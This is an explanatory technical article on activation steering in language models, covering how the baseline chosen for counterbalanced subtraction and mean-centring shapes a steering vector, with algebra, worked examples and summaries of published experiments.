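# Counterbalanced subtraction in activation steering: how the choice of baseline shapes the vector

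## What is a steering vector, and why is something subtracted to make one?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs. Partway through the computation, a program adds a fixed list of numbers called the steering vector. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. A good vector makes the output more affectionate, for example, or turns it to the subject of weddings. Researchers usually make such a vector by recording the model's internal state on text that shows the property they want and subtracting its internal state on some other text, the baseline. "Counterbalanced subtraction" is a name from 2023 for the subtraction step. Because the vector is the difference between the two internal states, a different baseline gives a different vector.

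### Layers, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the usual design, each token first becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this path as a residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

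An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, each activation has 1,600 numbers. A forward pass is a single run of the model over a text.

The usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so moving an activation along that direction gives more of the concept. In word vectors, for example, adding the step from "man" to "woman" to "king" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples,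 such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment and truthfulness, but each concerns one concept in particular models on a particular dataset, so none shows that the next concept someone wants to steer has a direction of its own.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. Layers only ever add to the stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this doesn't mean a vector added at layer 6 will reach the end intact and have a predictable effect there. Every later layer reads the altered stream and responds to it non-linearly, so the final list differs from the original by the added vector plus the change in what the later layers contribute. Experimenters therefore have to test whether steering works in each case.

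### "Love" minus "Hate"

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, a simple method that uses two short prompts and requires no training.

1. Run GPT-2 XL on the prompt "Love" and record the activations just before layer 6.
2. Run it on the prompt "Hate" and record the activations at the same place. If one prompt has fewer tokens than the other, pad it with spaces until they match.
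3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient, here 5, which sets the strength.
5. Start a forward pass on a new prompt, "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the scaled difference to the activations of the first few tokens, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

GPT-2 XL continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the addition, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it. This example was chosen as the best of thirty samples. In a less selective comparison, which took the best of three, the continuation changed from "you're a coward" to "you're a wonderful person".

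In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues tested steering systematically. They gave Meta's LLaMA-3 8B the openings of negative film reviews and used a love–hate vector to push for positive continuations. The success rate rose from about 42% to 67%, but the text also became much less fluent, with the disfluency score rising from 6.1 to 15.2.

In the example, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the subtraction doesn't compare the two words directly. Both runs start with the same start-of-text marker, and its activation cancels because it can't be affected by the tokens that follow. At the next position, the subtraction is "Love" minus "H", and the activation for "H" contains no information about "ate" yet. At the position after that, it is a padding space (following "Love") minus "ate" (following "H"). The vector still worked, but it must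 contain something about whole words and fragments, and about spaces and letters, alongside whatever it contains about affection.

The activation on "Love" reflects everything the model represents about the input, including that it is a capitalised English word at the start of a text. It also contains the shared offset, a large component that nearly all activations at that layer have in common. Multiplying the activation by 5 amplifies all of this along with the part one wants. Subtracting the activations of a second prompt removes whatever the two prompts have in common, ideally leaving mostly the wanted part.

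Turner and colleagues list "Love" minus a blank prompt among their failures. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". This is weak evidence about baselines because it is a single completion, and they used a different layer (10) and a smaller coefficient (3). Whether pairing "Love" with "Hate" had really helped was also disputed from the start. A blank baseline can work. With "weddings" as the first prompt and a single space as the second, more than 90% of completions at the best layer mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

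### From two prompts to two datasets

With one prompt on each side, every accident of wording goes into the vector. The obvious remedy is to use many texts and average. Call the texts that show the wanted property the target set $T$, and the texts whose activations one subtracts the baseline $B$. The steering vector is then the difference in means:

$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\mathbf{a}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

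Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation on text $x$ at the chosen layer, and $|T|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of texts in the two sets. Activation Addition amounts to the case with one text in each set, computed separately at each token position. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives this general formula. It also gives a common fallback, which is to use the whole dataset, including the target examples, as the baseline when the target set has no natural counterpart.

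This recipe is in common use. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 personality traits to audit open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). For each trait, the target set contains the model's responses when instructed to show the trait, and the baseline contains its responses under the contrary instruction. The study averages the activations over all the tokens of a response, while other studies use only the last token.

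Averaging shrinks the effect of incidental differences, such as one target text mentioning rain or another being long, as the sets grow. It does not remove differences that run through a whole set. If the target texts are consistently longer than the baseline texts, the vector will include length however many texts there are. An attribute other than the target that differs systematically between the two sets is called a confound. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that even when the model has a clean direction for the target concept, the direction recovered from contrasting data can be contaminated by other factors that occur alongside it.

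A theorem from the research group EleutherAI shows both why people trust the difference in means and why it can pick up confounds. It concerns every linear readout of the activations (a weighted sum of their numbers, plus a constant) that predicts the labels better than a fixed guess would. EleutherAI proved that adding the difference in means raises the value of all these readouts, and that no other direction has a better worst case. The labels may match the model's own concept only imperfectly, as human labels of what is true might, but adding the difference in means still raises a readout of that concept if the readout predicts the labels better than a fixed guess. If text length also predicts the labels, the readout of length rises too.

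### Two meanings of "counterbalanced"

Despite its name, a "counterbalanced" subtraction in the 2023 usage need not address this problem. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) describes the general method as creating some second vector and subtracting it from the first, in the hope that a useful feature remains, so any second vector qualifies.

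Counterbalancing has a stricter meaning in experimental design. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines it as a technique for spreading practice effects evenly across the conditions of an experiment when the same people take part in each one. If everyone did task A before task B, a better score on B might only reflect practice, so half the participants do B first. The equivalent for datasets is a balanced design, in which every unwanted attribute is equally common in the target set and the baseline.

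The distinction predates language-model steering. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a "smile vector" for image generators by subtracting the average internal representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. This is a counterbalanced subtraction in the 2023 sense. But White used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where women smile more often than men. From White's counts, men make up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the rest. The vector therefore pointed away from "male" as well as towards "smiling", so removing a smile from a portrait also made the face more masculine. A larger sample with the same skew would have had the same problem. White then duplicated images until both sides had the same mix of men and women and recomputed the averages, which removed the gender shift.

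The same method can separate attributes that really do occur together. In CelebA, three quarters of the smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with less than a quarter of the other faces, because people tend to open their mouths when they smile. After balancing, White had one vector for smiling and another for opening the mouth, and could apply them separately.

Balancing requires knowing what to balance and having labels for it. White's vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance it. Instead, White took ordinary images, blurred them with software, and subtracted the average of the originals from the average of the blurred copies. Each picture appeared in both averages, so differences in brightness between pictures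 cancelled out.

The counterpart for text is the matched pair, two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes 200 such pairs for each of five personality traits, with the two sentences in each pair matched for length, topic and syntax. Pairing does not change the arithmetic, since the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the two averages, so all the benefit comes from the choice of texts.

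"Love" and "Hate" are therefore counterbalanced in the first sense but not in the second, because they differ in number of tokens as well as in sentiment. Larger contrasts can fail in the same way, for instance when the two sides end in different answer letters. From here on, "counterbalanced subtraction" has only its 2023 meaning, and "balanced design" refers to the other.

### Three vectors for love

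Suppose someone wants a vector for love and has chosen the prompt "Love", the model and the layer. They could subtract the activation on "Hate", the activation on a blank prompt, or the average activation on a broad sample of ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) call the last option mean-centring in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, and apply it to a collection of loving texts, among other things. All three are counterbalanced subtractions, and each result could reasonably be called "the love vector".

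Subtracting "Hate", a blank prompt or average text from "Love" gives three different vectors. Any two of them differ by the difference between their baselines. For example, "Love" minus "Hate" differs from "Love" minus the blank prompt by the activation on the blank prompt minus the activation on "Hate". At a coefficient of 5, the model receives five times that difference, which may affect the output. As ojorgensen points out, love and hate may be separate directions in the model rather than two ends of one. If so, "Love" minus "Hate" pushes the output towards both more love and less hate, while "Love" minus average text may push it only towards more love. Which of the three vectors comes closest to isolating love, if any does, depends on what each baseline has in common with the prompt "Love" and on what else it brings in.

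## What does the difference between two averages contain?

A difference in means contains the target feature plus every other attribute that is more common in one set than in the other, each in proportion to how much more common it is. This follows if attributes add up, so that being about sport, for example, contributes the same vector to an activation whatever else is true of the text. Language models satisfy that assumption only roughly.

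### The algebra

Suppose that a text either has an attribute or lacks it. The activation on text $x$ is then

$$\mathbf{a}(x) \;=\; \mathbf{c} \;+\; t(x)\,\mathbf{d} \;+\; \sum_j z_j(x)\,\mathbf{u}_j \;+\; \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(x)$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is the shared offset. The target feature adds $\mathbf{d}$, and $t(x)$ is 1 for texts that show the target and 0 for texts that don't. Other attributes, such as being formal or being about sport, each add a vector $\mathbf{u}_j$, and $z_j(x)$ is likewise 1 or 0. The last term is noise specific to each text, and it averages to zero over many texts.

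Now average over the target set $T$. Every text in it shows the target, so $\mathbf{d}$ appears in full, while attribute $j$ appears in proportion to $p_j^T$, the share of target texts that have it. The average over the baseline $B$ has no $\mathbf{d}$, and has the baseline's own shares $p_j^B$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; \mathbf{d} \;+\; \sum_j \left(p_j^T - p_j^B\right)\mathbf{u}_j \;+\; \left(\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_T - \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_B\right)$$

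The offset cancels because it is the same in both averages. An attribute that occurs in 70% of both sets also cancels. An attribute that is more common in the target set stays in the vector, and one that is more common in the baseline enters with a minus sign, so steering pushes the output away from it. For graded attributes such as length, the comparison is between the average values in the two sets instead of how often the attribute occurs.

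If a fraction $q$ of the baseline texts show the target, $\mathbf{d}$ enters the difference with weight $1-q$ instead of 1, so a few stray target texts do little harm. A common fallback is to use the whole dataset as the baseline, including the target examples. The resulting vector is exactly $1-q$ times the difference between the target examples' average and the average of the rest. It points in the same direction, and a larger coefficient makes up for the lost length.

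### Removing, isolating and adding

The 2023 post by ojorgensen assumes the same kind of sum and argues that counterbalanced subtraction had been serving several purposes at once. In the formula, these purposes differ only in which attributes have a gap between the two sets.

One purpose of subtracting a baseline average is to remove the offset, which is the centre of all activations. If an activation is a feature plus this offset, subtracting the offset leaves the feature. An average over broad text can estimate the offset.

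Subtraction can also isolate one feature among several. The average activation on sports stories contains a sports feature, a story feature and the centre. The average on stories of many kinds contains the story feature and the centre, so subtracting it should leave only the sports feature. To check this, ojorgensen took such vectors from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and looked up the vocabulary items they pointed to most strongly. With only the centre subtracted, the sports vector gave "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which could come from any exciting story. With the average over mixed stories subtracted, it gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". Eight words for one vector is anecdotal evidence, but the change is consistent with the formula.

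The formula also shows a small flaw in the sports example, because the mixed stories have genres of their own. If they were split evenly among sports and four other genres, the sports feature would have a weight of 0.8 in the vector and each of the other genres a weight of −0.2. The vector would then push the model towards sports and slightly away from genres such as fantasy and romance.

The remaining use of a baseline is to add a second feature on purpose, as "Love" minus "Hate" does if the two have separate directions. The hate feature then has a gap of −1, because it is present throughout the baseline and absent from the target. ojorgensen steered GPT-2 Small with fantasy stories minus sports stories, on a prompt about a boy kicking a football. The boy went to the gym in the unsteered continuation, but with steering he went to a lake, where a strange creature woke him. There is no run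 with the fantasy vector alone, so this example doesn't show whether subtracting sport contributed anything.

Adding a feature this way is fine if it is intended, but the same arithmetic causes problems when the baseline adds a feature that nobody has noticed.

### A worked example

Suppose the target feature has length 1 and one other attribute, a topic, has length 2 and is at right angles to it. The topic could plausibly be twice as large because a text's subject affects nearly every word, while a trait such as politeness may show in only a few.

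Suppose 90% of the target texts are on the topic, but only 10% of the baseline texts are. The gap is 0.8, so the vector is 1 unit of target and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of topic, or (1, 1.6). Its length is √(1 + 2.56) ≈ 1.89, and its cosine with the target direction is 1/1.89 ≈ 0.53. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Steering with this vector mostly steers towards the topic, and changing the coefficient doesn't help because it scales both parts equally.

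If instead the shares are 55% and 45%, the gap is 0.1, the vector is (1, 0.2) and the cosine is 0.98. So the two sets don't need to match perfectly. A modest imbalance in a large attribute barely changes the vector's direction, while a severe one largely determines it.

Collecting more texts with the same 90–10 split would not have removed the topic component from the vector. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each direction, the random error in each coordinate is about 0.14 with 100 texts in each set and about 0.014 with 10,000. The 1.6 units of topic remain in both cases.

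More data does shrink imbalances that arise by chance. If each set has 50 texts, drawn from a source where half the texts are on the topic, the on-topic shares of the two sets will typically differ by about 0.1. That difference puts 0.2 units of topic into the vector, as much as the 55–45 split did. With 5,000 texts in each set, the typical difference falls to 0.01.

The topic and target directions are at right angles here only for convenience, and the bias formula holds at any angle. But when the two directions overlap, the cosine with the target is a misleading measure of the vector's purity, because adding some of the topic direction can raise it. Something like the skewed case also occurs in real models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics and got a mean-based vector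 whose cosine with the topic direction was 0.85.

### Matched pairs and counterfactuals

Matched pairs remove the need to list the attributes to balance. They set every gap in the formula except the target's to zero, including the gaps for attributes that nobody thought of. They also reduce noise, because much of what distinguishes a text from the others in its set also appears in its partner and cancels in the subtraction.

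Park, Choe and Veitch turned this idea into a definition in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept as a factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. The concept "male to female", for example, has counterfactual pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", which differ only in that factor. A concept has a linear representation if the differences within all its pairs point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ.

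They tested this on the output word vectors of LLaMA-2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, countries and capitals, and translations between languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in each pair. They then checked whether each pair's difference lined up with the average of the other pairs better than the differences between random pairs of words did. It did for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, which doesn't seem to have a direction.

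Suppose French text is disproportionately about men. A probe (a classifier that detects a concept from the activations) could then use maleness as evidence that a text is French, and maleness would become part of its "French" direction. Park and colleagues point out that a direction built from pairs such as "king" and "roi" avoids this confound, because both words in each pair have the same gender.

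Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. If an attribute can't vary separately from the target, no choice of pairs will remove it from the difference.

Steering requires pairs of whole contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts must give different probabilities for the target concept without affecting any separable concept. Park and colleagues concede that such prompts are hard to find, and they built their steering vectors from the word pairs instead, using a mathematical link between the two kinds of vector. The male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely word after "Long live the", in place of "king", and did not change the choice between "King"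 and "king".

That link holds only for the last layer's output, just before the model turns it into word probabilities, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes, whereas most steering happens in the middle layers. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object to the formulation's reliance on single-token pairs, which rules out complex or context-dependent concepts. They work with differences between activations, scaled to a common length so that no pair counts for more than another. So the theorems don't apply to an ordinary steering vector, but the idea of a counterfactual pair does, and it remains the best available description of what a baseline should look like.

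When exact pairs are unavailable, a second dataset with the confound reversed can partly replace them. Marks and Tegmark tried this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using statements about which country a city is in to look for a "truth" direction. In the true statements, the city and country are also closely associated, so association is a confound. In negated statements ("The city of Beijing is not in China"), the closely associated pairs are the false ones. If the first dataset gives $\mathbf{d} + g\mathbf{u}$, the second gives $\mathbf{d} - g\mathbf{u}$, and pooling them leaves $\mathbf{d}$. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two separate directions were roughly at right angles, as they would be if truth and association contributed equal and independent amounts.

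Marks and Tegmark scored each vector by how far it moved the model from treating false statements as false (0) to treating them as it treats true ones (1). They tested the vectors on a different kind of statement, Spanish–English translations. Pooling raised the city-based vector's score from 0.77 to 0.85. But pooling "larger than" with "smaller than" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26, and they had no explanation for the fall. Reversing one suspected confound evidently doesn't guarantee that the two datasets match in other respects.

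The same subtraction can extract a confound deliberately. *No Training Wheels* (2025) compares groups of images that share a class but differ in confounding attributes. The class cancels, so the difference in means is the confound's direction. The method then removes that direction from an image classifier's activations.

### Other ways to extract a direction

The difference in means is one way to get a direction from two labelled sets. Another is to train a classifier to tell the sets apart and use its weights. A third is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared these methods on the same contrastive pairs.

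Their main theorem is that the difference in means is the vector that minimises the average squared distance between a steered baseline activation and its partner in the target set. This follows from the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error. In the idealised case where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector. The principal component of the differences is then undefined because the differences don't vary, and the principal component of the activations may point in an irrelevant direction. A classifier that starts from zero moves in the direction of the mean difference on its first training step, but it can drift away later.

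The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, and seven behaviours in multiple-choice form. The mean difference produced the highest average probability of the target answer on all seven. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), that probability was 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for both versions of principal component analysis. On open-ended questions, however, the classifier had a larger effect than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours.

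Marks and Tegmark gave one reason why a classifier's weights can make a poor steering vector. Suppose a feature varies independently of truth, but its direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. The feature's average is the same in both sets, so the difference in means is exactly the truth direction. A classifier trained by logistic regression tilts away from that direction, because the feature interferes with telling the two sets apart. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes from the one that moves an example from one class to the other. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in means from the city statements scored 0.77 on the test above, and the classifier direction scored 0.13. But in the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage may depend a good deal on the model.

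None of these methods corrects for confounding in the dataset. "Optimal" in Im and Li's theorem means optimal for moving this baseline onto this target set. In the worked example, the best such move includes 1.6 units of topic, because the target texts are more often on the topic. The table applies the other methods to the same example and gives the cosine of each method's direction with the true target direction, for two sets of equal size, plenty of data and a noise level of 1. The classifier is a linear discriminant, which divides the difference in means by the variation within each set.

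| Topic share in target set / baseline | Difference in means | Classifier | First principal component of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The principal component does badly even when the sets are nearly balanced, because topic varies most. At 90–10, the classifier does somewhat better than the mean because it can use the tenth of each set where topic and label don't match to discount the topic. At 100–0 there are no such examples, and all three methods return the same contaminated direction. No method could separate topic from target here, because the data don't contain the information needed to do it.

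Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, encountered this problem with a small Llama model on logic problems. They subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, but the correctness of an answer coincided almost perfectly with the label the model had given. When they applied the vector to problems the model could already solve, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. With a vector from principal component analysis, it fell to 44.2%.

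A second limit applies even to clean data. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector is the average move from baseline to target, so there is no reason to expect it to suit a text that is already at the target.

### When attributes don't add up

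The argument so far assumes that the target adds the same vector to every text. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker condition, under which changing a concept always moves the activation in the same direction but not necessarily by the same amount. If only the weaker condition holds, the difference in means still points in the right direction, but it will be too long for some texts and too short for others.

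The more serious failure is when the property changes how the model represents other attributes. Irony about politics, for instance, might not be the irony vector plus the politics vector. To allow for this, add a term $t(x)\,z(x)\,\mathbf{w}$ to the activation, which is present only when a text has both the target and the topic. The difference in means, leaving out noise, becomes

$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; \mathbf{d} \;+\; \left(p^T - p^B\right)\mathbf{u} \;+\; p^T\,\mathbf{w}$$

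A balanced design removes the middle term and leaves the last one. If half the texts in each set are on the topic, the result is $\mathbf{d} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{w}$. The correct shift is $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{w}$ for texts on the topic and $\mathbf{d}$ for the others, so the result is wrong for both halves. Matched pairs have the same limitation. If all the pairs are about politics, they give a vector for irony about politics, however well matched they are.

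Brain imaging researchers faced this problem when they scanned people doing a task, subtracted a scan of a simpler task, and attributed the difference to the extra mental step. This method assumes "pure insertion", meaning that the extra step leaves the others unchanged. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston et al., 1996) showed a case where this assumption fails. Retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate a region at the base of the temporal lobe, but it strongly changed that region's response to recognising the object. The paper recommended factorial designs, which test every combination of the components, so that researchers can measure the interaction instead of assuming there is none.

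The same design works on activations. It uses four averages, one each for texts with both the target and the topic, only the target, only the topic, and neither. The target's effect in texts with the topic minus its effect in texts without the topic equals $\mathbf{w}$.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did something similar with words that can be either a noun or a verb, such as "walk". They split the average activation for each word in each role into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the role and an interaction. In six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction made up under 1% of the structure at the input and grew with depth. At its largest it made up 10–25%, while the part shared by all verbs or all nouns made up only 4–8%. A vector for "verb minus noun" would therefore miss most of what distinguishes a word's two uses.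 For the contrast between subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, about the size of the shared part. These are small models and grammatical categories, so the figures don't transfer directly to traits like honesty, but they show that the interaction can be larger than the effect being extracted.

Models can also use the interactions. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts in which one event runs from, say, January to March, and another of the same length starts in May. The model has to combine all three months to name the month when the second event ends. They split the activations in the same way and found that deleting the interaction between the first two months at layers 15–17 sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, deleting everything except the mean and the three-way interaction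 raised accuracy above that of the unmodified model. The task is a favourable case for interactions because it depends on relations by construction, but an additive model would still have discarded the part of the activations that Llama was using.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) also finds that depth matters. Additivity breaks down in the last layers, where the prediction of the next token increasingly dominates the activation. The paper argues that middle layers give the best task vectors because the task is most cleanly represented there. This is a reason to compute a difference in means in the middle of the model, though the growth in Houghton and colleagues' data suggests that some interaction will already be present.

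How much this matters in practice depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variance in steering directions to a concept appearing differently in different contexts, which a single vector can't represent. Reweighting the prompts barely changed the vector, whose cosine with the original stayed above 0.99. For concepts that vary this way, a better-matched baseline would still remove the confounds, but the resulting vector would be an average over several directions. A separate vector for each kind of context might work better.

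## What does subtracting the average of ordinary text achieve?

Subtracting the average of ordinary text removes the shared offset, which would otherwise make up most of the vector, but keeps almost everything that sets the target texts apart from ordinary text. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed this step, mean-centring, for properties such as being a fantasy story, which have no obvious opposite in the way that love has hate.

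### Why activations sit far from zero

Two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero. Activations, however, lean in a common direction, which researchers call anisotropy. The usual measure, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) attributes to Ethayarajh, is the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. This average would be about zero if activations spread evenly around the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares typical transformers with evenly spread vectors of the same dimension, and the transformers' averages are far too high to be chance.

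The size of the offset depends on the model and the layer. Jorgensen and colleagues found an offset at every layer of all four sizes of GPT-2, though in the two largest it started small and grew over the first few layers. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models from 2021 and 2022, also had a substantial offset, while Llama 2 had a much smaller one.

Newer architectures also have this offset. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trained a small Qwen3 model and found that the average activation grew relative to the activations as a whole during training. In a deep layer late in training, almost every token's activation had a positive cosine with the average, and the average was almost exactly aligned (cosine near 0.99) with the activations' dominant direction. They wanted to remove the average because it spoils training with low-precision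 numbers, not because of steering, so their work is independent evidence that the offset is large.

Nobody has settled why the offset exists, but the subtraction works the same way whatever the cause. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes earlier work that attributes the offset to rare tokens, because training keeps pushing their representations in the same direction. That work also found that subtracting the average leaves the representations almost evenly spread. ojorgensen guesses that the offset lets a model represent how strong a feature is. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so half a unit of "loving" and five units would become identical if nothing else were present. Adding a fixed offset to both keeps them different after rescaling.

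### A raw average is mostly offset

Suppose the offset has length 10, and the fantasy and sports features each have length 2, at right angles to the offset and to each other. The average activations on fantasy stories and on sports stories then have a cosine of 100/104, or about 0.96, because they share the offset. If the raw fantasy average is scaled to length 1 and used for steering, its fantasy component has a length of only about 0.2. Subtracting the offset from both averages reduces their cosine to 0 and leaves only the fantasy feature in the fantasy steering vector.

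Something close to this happens in GPT-2 XL. ojorgensen had ChatGPT write 200 short stories in each of three genres, then averaged each genre's activations at layer 29 of 48. ojorgensen multiplied each average by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what a vector represents.

| Vector | Five highest-scoring tokens |
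|---|---|
| Fantasy, science fiction or sports, raw | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Fantasy minus average text | Elven, warrior, jewel, enchantment, realms |
| Science fiction minus average text | cosmic, interstellar, asteroid, disemb, dimensional |
| Sports minus average text | swirling, clenched, sto, pounding, flames |
| Sports minus mixed stories | applause, clinch, cheering, spectators, scoreboard |

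The three raw vectors share their top five tokens in the same order. Results were similar at most other layers, except the first few, where the raw lists already differed. The layer numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the later paper by Jorgensen and colleagues prints the "Elven, warrior, jewel" list under layer 1 and gives other fantasy words for layer 29. The contrast between raw and centred vectors is the same in both accounts.

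### The procedure

Mean-centring is a difference in means whose baseline is a sample of text like the model's training data. For GPT-2, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 short documents from an open reconstruction of its training set. They averaged activations at one layer over all tokens of all texts, then scaled the difference in means and added it at the final token position while the model generated text.

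*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centring does not change a vector that is already a difference in means, because the subtraction has already cancelled the offset. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that "Love" minus "Hate" worked partly because it was an accidental form of mean-centring.

A rough calculation shows what goes wrong without the subtraction. Let the current activation be the offset $\mathbf{c}$ plus the content of the current text, $\mathbf{s}$. Adding $k$ times a raw average, which is the offset plus the target feature $\mathbf{d}$, gives

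$$(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}) + k(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{d}) \;=\; (1+k)\,\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s} + k\,\mathbf{d}$$

The next layer rescales this to a standard length. If the offset accounts for most of the length, the layer receives roughly $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}/(1+k) + \mathbf{d}\,k/(1+k)$. With a coefficient of 5, the text's content shrinks to a sixth and the feature enters at five sixths of its natural strength. A larger coefficient shrinks the text's content further and still can't push the feature above its natural strength. A centred vector gives $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}+5\mathbf{d}$ before rescaling, so the feature can be made as strong as desired and the text's content shrinks much less. If this account is right, a raw vector should still steer, but only weakly, and it should also weaken the prompt's influence.

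### Did pairing help at all?

The 2023 post that introduced "Love" minus "Hate" said that pairing two prompts worked better than adding "Love" alone, and that subtracting even a single space would help. A commenter asked for evidence, then rated completions without knowing which vector had produced them. With both vectors multiplied by five, the completions from "Love" were more loving in 15 trials and those from "Love" minus "Hate" in 12. Each vector gave the more coherent completion in 13 trials. In several trials the commenter couldn't tell the two apart.

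Turner and colleagues replied that their evidence probably hadn't come from the love–hate pair. They said pairing had worked better in their early tests, but they had no experiment to cite.

The commenter first attributed the result to TransformerLens, the software library used in the experiments, because it removes a mean from everything the layers write into the residual stream. Turner and colleagues replied that this adjustment leaves the model's computations unchanged, and the commenter withdrew the explanation. The library makes the numbers within each vector average to zero, which GPT-2's own rescaling does anyway. It doesn't remove the shared offset, which is an average over many texts.

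A 15–12 split would be unsurprising if there were no difference, since 27 coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 70% of the time. But a test this small would also miss a true preference of 70 to 30 more than half the time. The result is evidence against a large benefit for this prompt pair, but it doesn't show whether there is a modest one. There was also only one rater, and the test used a layer and coefficient that already worked well for the pair.

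### Three tests of mean-centring

In their first test, Jorgensen and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic. They gave it the first halves of 95 toxic comments and used separate classifiers to score its continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The main target set was 500 short loving texts written by GPT-3.5. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary text from that of the loving texts produced a vector that scored better on both measures than the loving average alone, "Love" minus "Hate", or no steering. A vector made the same way from non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of target set also mattered.

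The comparison with "Love" minus "Hate" doesn't isolate the baseline, because one vector came from 500 texts and the other from two words. The raw loving average is the better control, but the paper lists only one steering strength for loving text, 65, so the raw vector, which the offset makes longer, may not have had a suitable strength. Jorgensen and colleagues also didn't measure fluency, and many of the printed continuations are barely coherent.

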